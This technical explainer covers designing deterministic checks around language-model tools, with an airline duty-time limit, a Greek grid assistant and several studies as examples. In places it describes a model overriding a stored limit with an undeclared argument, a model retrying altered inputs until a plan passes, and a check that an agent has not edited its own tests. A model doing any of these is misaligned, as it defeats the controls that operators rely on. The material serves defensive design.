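### Leaving the limit out of the tool description

Before a model can call a tool, it needs a description of what the tool does and which arguments it takes. The developer can leave the limit out of this description. The runtime, the program that carries out tool calls for the model, then adds the limit before it runs the evaluator. For the flight-time check, the model might see only this:

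`check_flight_time(crew_id, date)`

After looking up the crew and the limit, the runtime would make a different call:

`evaluate(flight_minutes=520, limit_minutes=480)`

Even if the tool description leaves out the limit field, a model may add `limit_minutes=540`, perhaps because a user told it to or because similar tools appeared in its training data. JSON Schema, a common format for tool descriptions, allows undeclared fields unless the developer forbids them. If the runtime merges the model's arguments with its own, the model's 540 could overwrite the stored 480. A safer runtime rejects any call with an unknown field and builds the evaluator's inputs itself.

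A model that can run database commands through another tool may be able to edit the parameter store directly, even if the developer designed the flight-time check carefully. Mylonas and colleagues give their model nine permitted tools and no direct access to databases. The software treats each proposed call as data, never as program code, and checks the tool's name and arguments before running anything.

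### When the limit is missing

When a limit is missing from the store, the evaluator should return no verdict and send the case to a person. Suppose someone loaded Table A without its first row, so the evaluator had no limit to compare with 520 minutes. A default of 9 hours would approve an illegal plan. A default of 8 hours would never approve too much flying under this table, but if the daytime row were missing instead, it would reject legal plans and nobody would notice the gap in the data. That default would also be a limit set by the developer and not by the FAA.

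*The Protection of Information in Computer Systems* (Saltzer and Schroeder, 1975) states the underlying principle for computer security. Under "fail-safe defaults", a system should deny access unless it finds a permission.

The difference can depend on how a programmer writes one line. Many programming languages represent a missing number as NaN, for "not a number", and every greater-than or less-than comparison with NaN is false. If the limit is NaN, the rule "reject if flight time is greater than the limit" lets the plan through, while "approve only if flight time is less than or equal to the limit" does not approve it. The two rules give the same result whenever both numbers are present.

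A missing setting can have the same effect as a missing number. ALPA is introducing new software for the rest rules in its calculator, and a row in a settings table turns it on. If the row is missing, every user gets the older software, which does not report rest violations. This is an ordinary way to phase in software, and the row was present in the live system in October 2026. But a pilot who sees no warning can't tell from that alone whether the software checked the rest rules and found no violation or never checked them.

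Mylonas and colleagues avoid this ambiguity in the grid assistant. The software leaves missing measurements as missing instead of converting them to zero. If the simulation fails to reach a solution, the operator sees that the assessment is unavailable instead of a report of zero violations.

An evaluator therefore needs a third result, besides "permitted" and "rejected", for when it can't find the limit. A planner can fix a plan that breaks the limit by changing the crew or the flights, but after a failed lookup she needs someone to repair the store or look up the rule.

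### Older designs from computer security

Keeping the limit and the check outside the model resembles the reference monitor, a much older idea in computer security. *Computer Security Technology Planning Study* (Anderson, 1972), a report for the US Air Force, is the main source for the idea. A reference monitor is a part of a computer system that stands between the users or programs requesting access (subjects) and the things they request access to (objects). It consults a database of permissions and records access attempts.

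In the duty example, the subject is the model acting for the planner and the object is the crew schedule. The parameter store takes the place of the permissions database, and the runtime, resolver and evaluator together form the monitor. A reference monitor has to meet three requirements:

- It must check every attempt. The model can have no other route to the crew schedule, such as a general editing tool.
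- Nobody without authority can tamper with it. The model must be unable to change the store, the code or the record.
- It must be small enough for people to verify. Table A has three rows, and a tester can try all 1,440 minutes of the day.

Mylonas and colleagues describe their control layer as a reference monitor. Its checks add 12 to 16 milliseconds to a request, so checking every attempt causes very little delay.

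A duty limit determines whether a plan is acceptable, so the Clark-Wilson model is closer to the problem than Anderson's design, which controls access. David Clark and David Wilson published the model in 1987 in *A Comparison of Commercial and Military Computer Security Policies*, where they argued that military systems mainly protect secrets, while businesses care more about preventing fraud and error in their records. Their model divides data into protected items and unverified input, and allows only certified programs to change the protected items.

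| Part of the Clark-Wilson model | Counterpart in the duty example |
|---|---|
| Constrained data item: data that the system protects | The stored limits, the crew records and the log of verdicts |
| Unconstrained data item: input that nobody has verified | The planner's message and the model's output |
| Transformation procedure: a certified program that may change protected data | The code that validates case facts and records verdicts, and the program that releases a new limit |
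| Integrity verification procedure: a test that protected data are in a valid state | A test that Table A has exactly one limit for every minute of the day |
| Access triple: a user, a program and the data on which that user may run it | The planner may run the flight-time check but not the program that releases limits |
| Separation of duty: no one person controls a whole sensitive process | One person proposes a new limit and another approves it |
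| Append-only log: a record that users can add to but not rewrite | The case facts, limit version and verdict for each request |

A Clark-Wilson rule requires a program that accepts unverified input to either turn it into valid protected data or reject it, for every possible input. When the input comes from a language model, the developer doesn't have to predict what the model will write, because the validating code must handle any output, including an impossible date or an extra field.

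Valid data can still be false. "05:00" is a correctly formatted report time, even for a crew that has to report at 04:30. The Clark-Wilson model deals with this partly by regularly checking records against the outside world, as when a shop counts its stock. An airline would have to compare its crew records with what happened.

### Rejecting a proposal or clipping it

When a proposal exceeds the limit, the software can reject it or clip it to the nearest allowed value. For a maximum θ and a proposed value u, clipping returns min(u, θ). The Agent Control Standard from OWASP, a software security organisation, allows for both. Mandl and colleagues describe a "guardian" program that can allow an agent's action, deny it, modify it or escalate it to someone else.

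Clipping makes no sense for the 04:30 crew. The software could change 520 minutes to 480, but the flights would still take 520. The planner needs different flights, another pilot or a later report time, and she has to choose between them.

Replacing a value that exceeds a limit with the nearest allowed value makes more sense for a setting that can take any value in a range. If a model proposes opening a valve to 80% and the limit is 60%, the software can set it to 60%. An automatic controller may need a new command every few seconds, and doing nothing may also be dangerous. Designers of insulin-dosing software face a similar choice.

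Clipping can hide a mistake. Suppose the right setting is 8%, but the model misplaces the decimal point and proposes 80%. Clipping to a limit of 60% would produce a permitted setting that is more than seven times the right amount. Rejecting the command would stop it and show someone the proposed 80%. Clipping can also break the relation between two values. If the model proposed 80% for both the inlet and the outlet of a tank, and only the outlet had a limit of 60%, clipping would leave the tank taking in more than it let out.

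Rejection can also lead the model to keep changing its request until something passes. If it is told that the plan is 40 minutes over, it might try again with a 05:00 report time that nobody at the airline has agreed to. Mylonas and colleagues limit the number of attempts by allowing five steps per request by default and not running an identical call twice, but only the crew records can show whether 05:00 is the real report time. Mandl and colleagues recommend letting the model stop and request a review, since forcing it to produce a result encourages guessing.

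In decision support, rejection is usually better than clipping because a person is there to change the plan. If the software does clip a value, it should show the original and clipped values together and prompt the person to approve the clipped one.

### Where to put the checkpoint

A system may call a model many times before anything happens in the outside world, and checking every draft would be wasteful. Mandl and colleagues propose letting the model's work vary freely inside a "Deterministic Envelope", which ends at a check before the result can affect anything that others rely on. An airline's assistant could draft ten crew schedules in different ways, and only the one the planner wanted to publish would have to pass the check. But if the drafting tool messaged pilots as soon as it assigned them, the check would have to come before the message.

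They write the check as

G(s, π(y)) = accept if and only if π(y) satisfies C

where s is the accepted state at the start, y is the model's result, π(y) contains only the properties that matter to later steps, and C is the set of conditions. For a crew schedule, π(y) would include the pilots, the flights and the report time but not the wording of the draft. C would include a "permitted" verdict from the evaluator. The organisation fixes C before the model starts, and the model cannot change it. A rejected result stays a draft, so no later step can build on it.

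The main example is an agent that adds a check for invalid bank account numbers to a payment system. In two imagined runs, the agent writes quite different code, and both versions pass every condition. A third run fails because the agent uses a software library that isn't on the approved list, even though the code may work. One condition checks that the agent hasn't altered the tests the system uses to judge its work.

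The example also shows that a checkpoint can miss what the requirements leave out. The written requirement doesn't mention account numbers in lower-case letters, so one accepted version might allow them and another reject them. Similarly, a crew schedule could pass a check of Table A and still break the 100-hour limit if nobody had included that limit in C.

How strict the check should be depends on how easily someone can verify the result and reverse its effects. If both are easy, Mandl and colleagues would let a model work for a long stretch before an automatic check. If the result is easy to verify but its effects are permanent, they want a strict check immediately before it takes effect. If the result is hard to verify but its effects are reversible, sampling or later review may be enough. If the result is hard to verify and its effects are permanent, they recommend human approval or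 not using a language model.

Flight time is easy to verify, and nobody can undo a flight, so a strict automatic check before departure is appropriate. By the same reasoning, a person should judge whether a delay was unforeseen. These recommendations come from reasoning alone, as Mandl and colleagues ran no experiments. They also developed the approach for software development, not aviation.

Coding tools already put their checks in different places, according to the product documentation that Mandl and colleagues compared in October 2026. Claude Code checks individual actions, while GitHub's Copilot cloud agent works on a separate copy of the code and cannot approve or merge its own changes. Some tools can also let a second model decide whether to approve an action. The check may then give different answers to the same case, and Mandl and colleagues leave open when it would still be reliable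 enough.

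## How can an answer show numbers the model did not write?

Even when the evaluator reaches the right verdict, the model can give the planner a wrong explanation of it. For the 04:30 crew, the evaluator rejects 520 minutes of flying because the limit is 480, but the model might write, "The plan is 10 minutes over the limit of 8 hours 30 minutes." The limit is 8 hours, so a planner who trusted that sentence would trim ten minutes and wrongly assume that the crew could fly.

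Developers have three main options. They can write the sentences in advance and let code fill in the numbers, check the numbers after the model writes its answer, or have the model write an identifier in place of each number and let code replace it with the value.

### Templates with slots

In the simplest design, the developer writes the whole sentence and leaves gaps for the values:

`Rejected: {planned} of flying exceeds the {limit} limit by {excess}.`

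Code fills the gaps in prewritten sentences with the evaluator's inputs and result, so the model cannot misquote them. But the developer has to foresee every kind of answer, and may not have written a sentence for a planner who asks which of two flights to drop.

Letting the model choose what goes into the gaps makes a template more flexible, but it gives the model back some control over the content. Fan, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Provenance Before Prose*, measured the effect on reports about statistical results already computed by other software. One set of reports compared brain scans of obese and normal-weight people. The team generated each report several times and measured how far the figures in different versions matched. In a separate set of clinical trial reports, reviewers checked whether the text reversed the result, for example by reporting a decrease as an increase.

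| How the report is produced | Overlap of figures between versions (brain scans) | Reports with a reversed result (clinical trials) |
|---|---|---|
| The model writes freely | 32.3% | 14 of 120 |
| The model writes, then a second pass checks and rewrites | 15.2% | 11 of 120 |
| The model picks the values and code writes them out | 61.1% | 17 of 120 |
| Code fixes the claims and the model writes linking prose | 98.5% | 0 of 120 |

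In the last row, code chooses which findings the report will contain. It also fixes each finding's source, numbers and direction of effect, and how strongly the text may state it. The high overlap shows that the content is stable, as expected when code writes it, but stable content can still be wrong. The trial results are more informative, although the test measured only whether the report preserved a direction already in the data. For a duty limit, the direction is whether the plan is over or under the limit, so code should write "over" or "under" as well as the numbers.

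Code should also calculate any difference the explanation mentions, such as the 40 minutes by which the plan exceeds the limit. In *FinVeriQA*, Rajpurohit, Phan and colleagues (2026) gave Mistral-7B, a small open model, 100 financial calculations, and it got 29 right. GPT-5 got 49 of the first 50 right, so this is mainly a weakness of small models, but doing the subtraction in code takes almost no extra work.

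### Checking numbers after the text is written

Rajpurohit and colleagues check the model's text before anyone sees it. Their system answers questions about company finances in four steps:

1. Python calculates the figures and writes them as notes, such as a quarter's revenue and its percentage change.
2. Mistral-7B writes an answer from the notes and cites them.
3. Code checks that every cited source exists and that every number in the answer appears somewhere in the notes.
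4. If the answer fails, the model tries once more. If it fails again, code builds the answer from a template.

This keeps out numbers the model invented, but a number from the notes can still be in the wrong place in the sentence. In the duty example, the notes would contain 520, 480 and 40, so the sentence "The 480-minute plan is 40 minutes under the 520-minute limit" would pass, even though it swaps the plan and the limit and reverses the verdict.

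A live test produced a related error. The team asked how NVIDIA's revenue and margins had changed in the last quarter. Every number in the answer passed the check on the first attempt, but all of them came from a sample file about AMD. The answer also left out the margins.

*Proof-Carrying Numbers* (PCN), a World Bank proposal (Solatorio, 2025), ties each number to one particular record. The model writes the number together with the identifier of a record that contains the quantity, the country or other entity, the date, the value and the unit. The display software compares the number with that record and marks it as verified only if the two match. A number without an identifier appears unmarked. The model can't add the mark itself, because the software ignores a tick or the word "verified" in the model's text. The swapped sentence would fail this check if the model attached the limit's identifier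 to 520.

The developer also has to decide what counts as a match. Solatorio allows exact equality, rounding, different ways of writing a scale (such as "K" for thousand), and approximate values with a word like "about". The rounding rule accepts a displayed value v against a stored value v* when

round(v) = round(v*)

When the rule rounds to whole numbers, it rounds both the stored value and the displayed one, so economic growth of 5.7% can appear as 6% but also as 6.4%. It would also accept "8.4 hours" for a limit of 8 hours. A safer rule would round only the stored value and require the displayed number to equal the result. For a limit, requiring the displayed number to equal the unrounded stored value is safer still, and Solatorio suggests this for drug doses.

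### Typed facts

In *Towards Verifiable Text Generation with Symbolic References* (2023), the model receives data with named fields and writes text that refers to those fields instead of stating their values. A parser, which is ordinary code, then inserts the values. The model in effect writes a new template for each answer, so the developer doesn't have to foresee every sentence.

A typed fact extends this idea. It is a value that code has bound to its variable, unit, time and source, and the model may cite it by identifier but not rewrite it. For the duty example, the model might write:

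`The plan is {F3} over the {F1} limit.`

Suppose the model writes "The plan is F3 over the F1 limit," where F1 is the flight-time limit and F3 is the excess. Code replaces the labels with their values to produce "The plan is 40 minutes over the 8-hour limit." The model can no longer change 8 hours into 8 hours 30 minutes. It can still cite F2, the planned flying time, instead of F1, so the answer should also list each cited fact with its name.

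### How the Greek grid assistant builds an answer

Mylonas and colleagues built typed facts into their assistant for the Greek transmission grid and tested the result in their study of September 2026. The system has four layers:

- The operator interface takes questions and displays answers, tool calls and requests for approval.
- The language model may produce only two kinds of output, a request to run a tool or a final answer.
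- The governance layer, which is ordinary code, checks every request and every answer, and keeps the record.
- The digital twin, a computer model of the grid, holds the measurements and runs the simulations.

When a tool finishes, code reduces its output to a few summary values, such as the maximum, the number of violations and the share of measurements present. Each value becomes a fact numbered F1, F2 and so on. The checked arguments of the request, such as the date and hour, become P1, P2 and so on. The model receives these facts instead of the raw data and refers to them only by identifier.

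The governance layer then replaces each identifier with its value. It adds a block of results listing every cited fact with its variable, value, unit, time and the tool call that produced it. A final line gives the tool and its arguments. If the model's answer contains a number it wrote itself, or an identifier that doesn't exist, the layer withholds the whole answer and displays a code-written version of the latest summary. It did this for 4 of the 331 answers in the main test. If fewer than half of the expected measurements are present, the operator receives a notice about incomplete data instead of an answer.

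Three of the nine tools need the operator's approval. One simulates the loss of power lines and the other two start forecasts. When the model proposes one of these, the layer holds the request and creates an approval token, a single-use code unrelated to the tokens that make up text. The layer binds the token to the operator, the session, the tool and the exact arguments, so approval to simulate the loss of one line can't authorise a simulation of another. By default, the token expires after 300 seconds. The operator approves through a prompt on the dashboard, so typing "yes" in the conversation has no effect.

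The token guarantees that the system runs what the operator approved, which may differ from what she asked for. In three runs, the model proposed the loss of one line when the request named two. The layer correctly waited for approval, but an operator would have had to notice the missing line.

### What the grid tests found

The benchmark's 118 tasks include looking up measurements, running simulations, combining several steps, and handling malformed requests, missing data and failed services. The main model, Mistral-Nemo with 12 billion weights, attempted the full set five times, for 590 runs. In a separate comparison, four models of 12 to 35 billion weights each attempted the set three times, for 1,416 runs in total.

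The team defined four invariants, which are rules that must hold on every run without exception:

- Only permitted tools run.
- No run exceeds its limit on the number of steps.
- No action that needs approval runs without it.
- Every number in the results comes from a tool's output or a checked argument.

Test software checked these rules against the system's records instead of the model's account. All four held on every applicable run in both sets of tests, although zero failures in a fixed benchmark cannot rule out failures elsewhere. They also held in tests with hostile instructions and corrupted data.

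The model's own work was less reliable. Mistral-Nemo chose the right tool and arguments in 96.5% of the 310 runs that tested this, and completed the task in 93.7% of all 590 runs. In the comparison of four models, success on ordinary tasks ranged from 87.1% to 92.5%, while the invariants held for all four. The model took nearly two seconds per request, compared with 12 to 16 milliseconds for the checks.

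The team tested what the governance layer contributed by removing it and giving the same model the same tools. All 45 runs that needed approval went ahead without getting it, and the tools' output supported the numbers in only 107 of 273 answers (39.2%). The comparison overstates the effect of typed facts alone, because removing the layer also removed the summaries and the other controls, and the model was prompted to answer directly instead of citing facts.

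A narrower test kept the identifiers and the other controls but switched off the summaries, the check on the final answer, or both. Each row covers 132 runs of tasks with numerical answers:

| Summaries | Check on the answer | Drafts that cited numbers only by identifier | Delivered answers with supported numbers | Tasks completed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| On | On | 130 | 132 | 119 |
| Off | On | 72 | 132 | 113 |
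| On | Off | 130 | 131 | 120 |
| Off | Off | 72 | 123 | 106 |

The summaries made the model much more likely to follow the rule about identifiers, and the check caught the drafts that broke it. With both switched off, 93.2% of answers still had supported numbers, compared with 39.2% without the whole layer. However, one of the two drafts the check withheld in the first row contained a correct number, and the system completed one more task with the check off.

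The team also tried the system without a language model, using fixed rules to choose the tool and code to write the answer. The invariants still held, but success on ordinary tasks fell from 92.5% to 77.4%, which is roughly what a developer loses by relying on templates alone. The fixed rules could not handle any multi-step tasks, and they mistook some requests about wind power for requests about solar power.

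These results come from one team, one simulated network and a benchmark that the team wrote. The test software also approved the proposals in place of an operator, so the study doesn't show how well real operators would review them.

### True numbers about the wrong thing

Suppose an operator asks the grid assistant whether voltages will be acceptable at 18:00 and receives this invented answer:

> The grid is secure at the evening peak, so no action is needed.
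>
> Voltage violations: 0 (hourly simulation, 14 October 2026, 17:00)

Code wrote the second line, and it is true, but the model passed the wrong hour to the simulation, so there may still be violations at 18:00. The first line is the model's own commentary. It contains no number, so the check doesn't reject it, but it claims more than the simulation tested, because counting voltage violations doesn't show whether the grid could survive the loss of a power line.

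In the main test, Mistral-Nemo chose the wrong tool or arguments in 11 of the 310 runs. Five answers used a similar but wrong set of data, such as forecast generation instead of forecast load. Three used a neighbouring hour, two started on the wrong day, and one returned the wrong number of notifications. Every number in these answers was genuine. The results block shows the source and time, but the operator can spot the error only if she compares them with her question. Mylonas and colleagues plan to add a list of easily confused sources so that the system asks for clarification before it retrieves anything.

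Much stronger models make similar mistakes when they write the numbers themselves. In *NumTrace*, Zhu, White and colleagues (2026) tested three models on 540 questions about US company filings. When asked how many shares the investment group Point72 held in the games company Take-Two, GPT-6 Astra answered 256. That number is in a filing, but it is the holding of one firm in the group, and the whole group held 2,854,645.

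| Model | Numbers that matched the source | Numbers that matched but described the wrong thing |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 98.8% | 5.3% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 99.0% | 6.2% |
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | 95.2% | 14.9% |

Both columns are shares of all the numbers the researchers could score. "The wrong thing" includes the wrong company, period, unit or quantity, as well as correct arithmetic on the wrong inputs. The exact rates depend heavily on the scoring software. Fixing its faults raised the share of Claude's numbers scored as describing the right thing from 70.8% to 93.8%, with no change to the answers. Some errors occurred because the search hadn't found the necessary filing.

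Zhu and colleagues record five properties of each number: the entity, the concept, the period, the unit and the scope (a single firm or its whole group). A duty limit needs similar labels, both in the store and in the answer. From the label "maximum flight time, two pilots, report time 00:00 to 04:59", the planner could tell whether the limit matched her crew, which she could not do from "limit: 8 hours" alone.

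Even when a number is printed and labeled correctly, the model's commentary can misinterpret it. In the brain-scan data that Fan and colleagues used, 10,041 connections differed between obese and normal-weight people, but only 8 still differed after the analysis adjusted for body mass index. A template could print 10,041 correctly below a sentence claiming that obesity has an independent effect on the brain. The team's system links the two counts and instructs the model to use cautious wording. Its reports averaged 0.75 overconfident sentences, compared with 2.25 for the template version. For a limit, the developer can go further and have code write the whole verdict sentence, with the model's commentary below it.

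Typed facts also reproduce any error in the source. Rajpurohit and colleagues changed one figure in a passage from a company filing and asked Mistral-7B a question about it. Checking the answer against the altered passage caught 35% of the errors, while checking it against the original caught 77%. But a system may have no correct original to check against. If someone enters 9 hours in the parameter store where the rule has 8, every answer will show 9.

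### The capital-markets traceability test

*Capital Markets LLM Reliability Score (CM-LRS)* (Ahuja, 2026) proposes that documents bankers prepare for clients and regulators should include a number only if someone can trace it to a deterministic computation. Ahuja, who works in investment banking, summarises the division of work as "predict with the LLM, calculate with code, decide with the human".

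For the 04:30 crew, the 40 minutes passes the test because the evaluator calculated it by subtraction. The 520 minutes comes from the crew schedule and the 480 minutes from the parameter store, so the test must accept recorded sources as well as calculations. A remark that pilots usually become tired after six hours would fail if the model had supplied that number from its training.

A number that fails the test isn't necessarily wrong. Ahuja also used language models to score four models on banking tasks, which the four did without calculation tools. The main judge, Claude Sonnet 4.6, was one of the four. For extracting bond terms, it gave itself and Claude Opus 4.7 full marks for numerical consistency. The reason to exclude an untraceable number is that a reviewer can't confirm it without finding the source or repeating the work.

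A strict version of the test also catches harmless numbers. An answer that mentions "Part 117" contains a number that no evaluator produced, so a simple check for digits would withhold the answer. The developer can avoid this by supplying the names of rules as typed facts too. The check would also miss "twice the limit", which makes a numerical claim without a digit.

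## What errors remain when the limit is outside the model?

When the evaluator reads the limit from a store, the model can no longer supply a wrong value for it, but the verdict can still be wrong. The table uses the example of the two-pilot crew that reports at 04:30 to fly for 8 hours and 40 minutes, which exceeds the 8-hour limit.

| What goes wrong | Example for the 04:30 crew | What can detect it |
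|---|---|---|
| A misread fact or unit | The model turns "8:40" into 8.4 hours | Comparing the figure with the flight schedule |
| A missing fact | Nobody supplies the report time | An evaluator that gives no verdict without it |
| The wrong limit for the case | The software reads the report time in another city's time zone | Comparing the time zone with the departure airport's |
| A case the rules or code did not foresee | The two pilots' body clocks are set to different regions | A route to a person for cases that don't fit, and reviews of approved plans |
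| A wrong or outdated value in the store | Someone entered 9 hours where the rule has 8 | Comparing the store with the regulator's current text |
| Approval without checking | The planner approves a plan for the wrong day | Test cases with known errors |

### Misread facts

If the model replaces the colon in "8:40" with a decimal point, the evaluator receives 8.4 hours, which is 16 minutes too short. The evaluator would still reject the plan under the 8-hour limit. With a later report time, however, the limit is 9 hours, and the plan might break only the limit of 100 hours in 28 days. A pilot who has already flown 91.5 hours in that period would reach 100 hours and 10 minutes, but the evaluator would calculate 99.9 hours and approve the trip. A range check wouldn't catch the error, because 8.4 hours is a plausible flight time.

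A similar mistake caused an accident in 2009, with no language model involved. An Emirates Airbus A340 was leaving Melbourne for Dubai with 275 people on board. The crew used a laptop to calculate the take-off speeds and engine settings from the aircraft's weight. The Australian Transport Safety Bureau's final report, *Tailstrike and runway overrun* (2011), describes how the first officer meant to enter 362.9 tonnes but entered 262.9. He probably hit the 2 key instead of the 3 next to it.

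The laptop calculated speeds and thrust for an aircraft 100 tonnes lighter than the actual one. When the captain called for the first officer to raise the nose, the aircraft was too slow to fly. Its tail struck the runway, and it lifted off only past the runway's end, after the captain selected full thrust. It hit a light and several antennas, disabling the airport's instrument landing system. The crew returned and landed, and ATSB (2009) recorded no injuries in its preliminary report.

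The airline's procedures included five checks meant to catch a wrong weight, and the error got past all of them:

- The pilots should have compared the laptop's weight aloud with the weight in the aircraft's flight computer. The cockpit was busy, and they never made the comparison.
- When the first officer later came to the wrong weight on the flight plan, he took it for a copying mistake and changed the 2 to a 3. The laptop's results stayed as they were.
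- The last check compared a speed that depends on the weight. The flight computer gave 265 knots and the laptop had given 225. The two should have been within 2 knots of each other, but the captain accepted the figure, possibly because both numbers ended in 5.

The pilots also compared the speeds they had entered in the flight computer with those on the flight plan. The two sets matched because they came from the same wrong calculation. A weight of 262.9 tonnes did not look strange to the pilots either, since their take-off weights over the previous two months had ranged from about 150 to 370 tonnes.

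Simple addition could have exposed the mistake. The ATSB pointed out that the laptop required only the take-off weight. If it had also required the weight without fuel and the weight of the fuel, it could have checked that these added up to the take-off weight. The aircraft weighed 226.6 tonnes without fuel, so a take-off weight of 262.9 tonnes would have meant 36.3 tonnes of fuel for a 14-hour flight. The actual fuel load was about 135 tonnes.

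Emirates later had two pilots calculate the take-off figures independently on separate laptops. Airbus developed a function that compares the speeds the pilots enter with limits the aircraft calculates from its own weight data. In a simulation using the figures from Melbourne, the function displayed a warning.

An organisation can trust its rules without having reason to trust the facts it enters into them. The laptop's output for 262.9 tonnes, the wrong weight, looked as authoritative as the output for the right weight would have. For the duty-time evaluator, a useful check compares figures that reached the software by different routes, such as the planner's "8:40" and the 520 minutes in the schedule. Comparing two copies of the planner's figure would show only whether it was copied accurately.

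### Missing facts

Sometimes nobody gives the model the fact that decides the case. In *The Limit Is in the Input, Not the Model*, Taukoor, Wang and Shankararaman studied this problem using commands to industrial controllers, the computers that run machines. One command, "Set machine speed to 100 RPM", is safe when the machine's light curtain (a protective beam) is clear, but the same words are unsafe when something interrupts the beam.

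The test had 50 instances, each combining a command with a state of the machine. The right answer was to deny the command in 33 instances and allow it in 17. The instances included 15 matched pairs, in which the same command should be allowed in one state and denied in the other. In 12 of these pairs, only one value differed, such as the level of a tank or whether a door was locked.

Four open models judged each instance from the command alone, then with the machine's permitted ranges and safety rules added, and then with its current state too. The researchers asked for each verdict five times and scored the most frequent answer. A pair counted as correct only if both verdicts were right.

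| Model | Command only | With ranges and rules | With ranges, rules and state |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B | 17 of 50; 0 pairs | 17 of 50; 0 pairs | 28 of 50; 4 pairs |
| Mistral Small 24B | 33 of 50; 0 pairs | 30 of 50; 0 pairs | 48 of 50; 13 pairs |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 29 of 50; 1 pair | 18 of 50; 0 pairs | 34 of 50; 0 pairs |
| Qwen 2.5 14B | 18 of 50; 1 pair | 6 of 50; 1 pair | 43 of 50; 11 pairs |

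Given only the command, Mistral 7B allowed every instance and Mistral Small 24B denied every instance, so neither distinguished safe instances from unsafe ones. The larger model scored higher only because the test contained more unsafe instances than safe ones.

No model could do this reliably from the text. A model that always gives the same answer to the same words gets exactly one instance in each pair right. Suppose instead that its answers vary at random, and that it gives the first instance's right answer with probability q. It then gives the second instance's right answer with probability 1 − q, so the expected number of right answers is

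q + (1 − q) = 1

Llama and Qwen solved three pairs without the machine's state, but their answers to those identical prompts also varied between repeats.

Adding the rules without the state made Llama and Qwen score worse, mainly because they often gave no clear verdict (Qwen in 37 of the 50 instances, Llama in 15). Declining to answer would have been sensible, but the prompt didn't offer that option, so the counts may also include badly formatted replies. Some replies mentioned that a value was missing and then assumed one.

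Adding the state helped three of the four models, but Llama still denied 94% of the instances. Taukoor and colleagues tested whether the models were using the values by swapping the two states within each pair, which reversed the correct answers. Mistral Small reversed both of its answers correctly in 14 pairs, Qwen in 11, Mistral 7B in 4 and Llama in 1. The values clearly affected the answers of the better models. But even Mistral Small got two of the 50 instances wrong when its prompt contained all the necessary information.

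Rules without state were useful for a different kind of command, one that asks for a value outside the permitted range. The command contains the value and the rules contain the range, so the model can compare them without knowing the state. Mistral 7B denied 8 of 35 such commands from the text alone and 32 when it also had the rules. Without the rules, Mistral Small denied all 35, but it also denied all 49 commands labelled harmless. With the rules, it still denied all 35 and allowed 31 of the harmless ones.

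The researchers also tested two safety filters that read only the command. Llama Guard 3 flagged none of the 28 commands whose safety depended on the machine's state. Granite Guardian 3 flagged 12 of them, but it also flagged 26 of the 49 harmless commands. Such filters can catch suspicious wording, but they have no information about the machine's state, such as whether a light curtain has been interrupted.

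A program that applied the rules directly got all 50 instances right, as it had to, because the same rules defined the right answers. The researchers wrote the commands and most of the rules themselves, and they ran nothing on real or simulated machines. The scores from this small test are weak evidence about models in general, but the argument about missing information doesn't depend on them.

The states in the test were also complete and current, which a factory can't guarantee. A light curtain may be clear when the software checks it and interrupted before the machine speeds up. Taukoor and colleagues therefore recommend making sure that a change after the check cannot invalidate the decision, and keeping the controller's own interlocks.

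In the duty-time system, the developer can make the report time a required field and have the evaluator return no verdict without it. However, a model may fill the field with a plausible guess, which will pass a format check. This is another reason to take the report time from the crew system or, if it isn't there, to ask the planner for it.

### The wrong limit for the case

An error in a case fact can also change which limit applies. Suppose the 04:30 crew starts in Denver, but the software converts all times to the time zone of the airline's head office in Chicago, where it is 05:30. The resolver looks up 05:30 in Table A and returns the 9-hour row, so the evaluator compares 520 minutes with 540 and approves the plan.

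The software has in effect applied a more generous limit by misreading a time, even though nobody has changed the limit and the comparison is correct.

The software would detect the error if it stored the time zone with the time and compared it with the zone of the departure airport. The developer can also have the evaluator repeat the check with the report time an hour earlier and an hour later. Here the earlier time would change the result from "permitted" to "rejected", and the software could ask someone to confirm the report time before it approves the plan. This repeat check catches only small errors. If the software had mistaken a time in UTC, the international reference time, for local time, it would have used 10:30 in October, and times an hour earlier or later would still fall in the 9-hour row.

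Stating the input alongside the limit can also help. If the answer reads "9 hours, for a report time of 05:30", a planner whose crew reports at 04:30 may notice that the time is wrong.

### Cases nobody foresaw

Suppose one pilot lives in New York and the other arrived there from London the night before. A 04:30 report time in New York counts as 04:30 for the first pilot but as 09:30 for the second if that pilot is still acclimated to London. If the developer assumed that a crew always shares one acclimated time, the software cannot record the difference. Using 09:30 for both would approve flying that the first pilot is not allowed to do.

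A format check can't detect this error, because 09:30 is a valid time. The model reads the whole request, so it might notice a remark such as "Jones only got in from London last night". The developer can let the model send unusual cases to a person, as long as it cannot approve them. Many requests won't contain such a remark, so someone should also review a sample of approved plans.

Checking the outcome can also reveal an error, whatever its cause. At Melbourne, the pilots had no display of the aircraft's actual or expected acceleration. Airbus told the ATSB that it was studying a function that would compare the two during the take-off run and warn the pilots of a large difference. The FAA said it had considered such systems before and found them more problematic than relying on good airmanship.

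For crew planning, the airline can compare planned report and flight times with the actual times. This check comes too late to help the crew on that trip, but it may reveal a kind of trip that the software keeps getting wrong.

### Wrong values in the store

A wrong value in the store affects every case that uses it, whereas a misread fact usually affects only one. If the first row of Table A were stored as 9 hours instead of 8, the software would approve up to an hour too much flying for any two-pilot crew reporting before 05:00. Planners may not report the error, because a limit that is too generous causes them no trouble, though they would soon object to one that rejected legal plans.

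A stored value stays the same until someone changes it, so one comparison with the regulator's text is enough to find a typing error. An outdated value is harder to catch because it was correct when someone entered it, so someone has to repeat the comparison whenever the regulator changes the rule.

Test cases can detect a wrong value in the parameter store only if their expected answers come from another source. An airline that generated its test cases from the store would get a perfect result, as the rule program did in the controller study, even with 9 hours in the wrong row. Someone should write the expected answers from the published rule without looking at the stored values.

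### Approving without checking

Human approval may do little to catch the errors that remain. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) defines automation bias as the tendency to rely too much on automated output while discounting information that contradicts it. The report describes a randomised experiment in which 2,784 people did an annotation task with suggestions labelled as coming from an AI system. Participants were less likely to correct wrong suggestions when doing so took extra effort, and those who viewed AI more favourably also corrected fewer.

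A similar difference in effort arises when a planner can approve a plan with one click but has to fill in a form to question it. The developer can remove that difference fairly easily.

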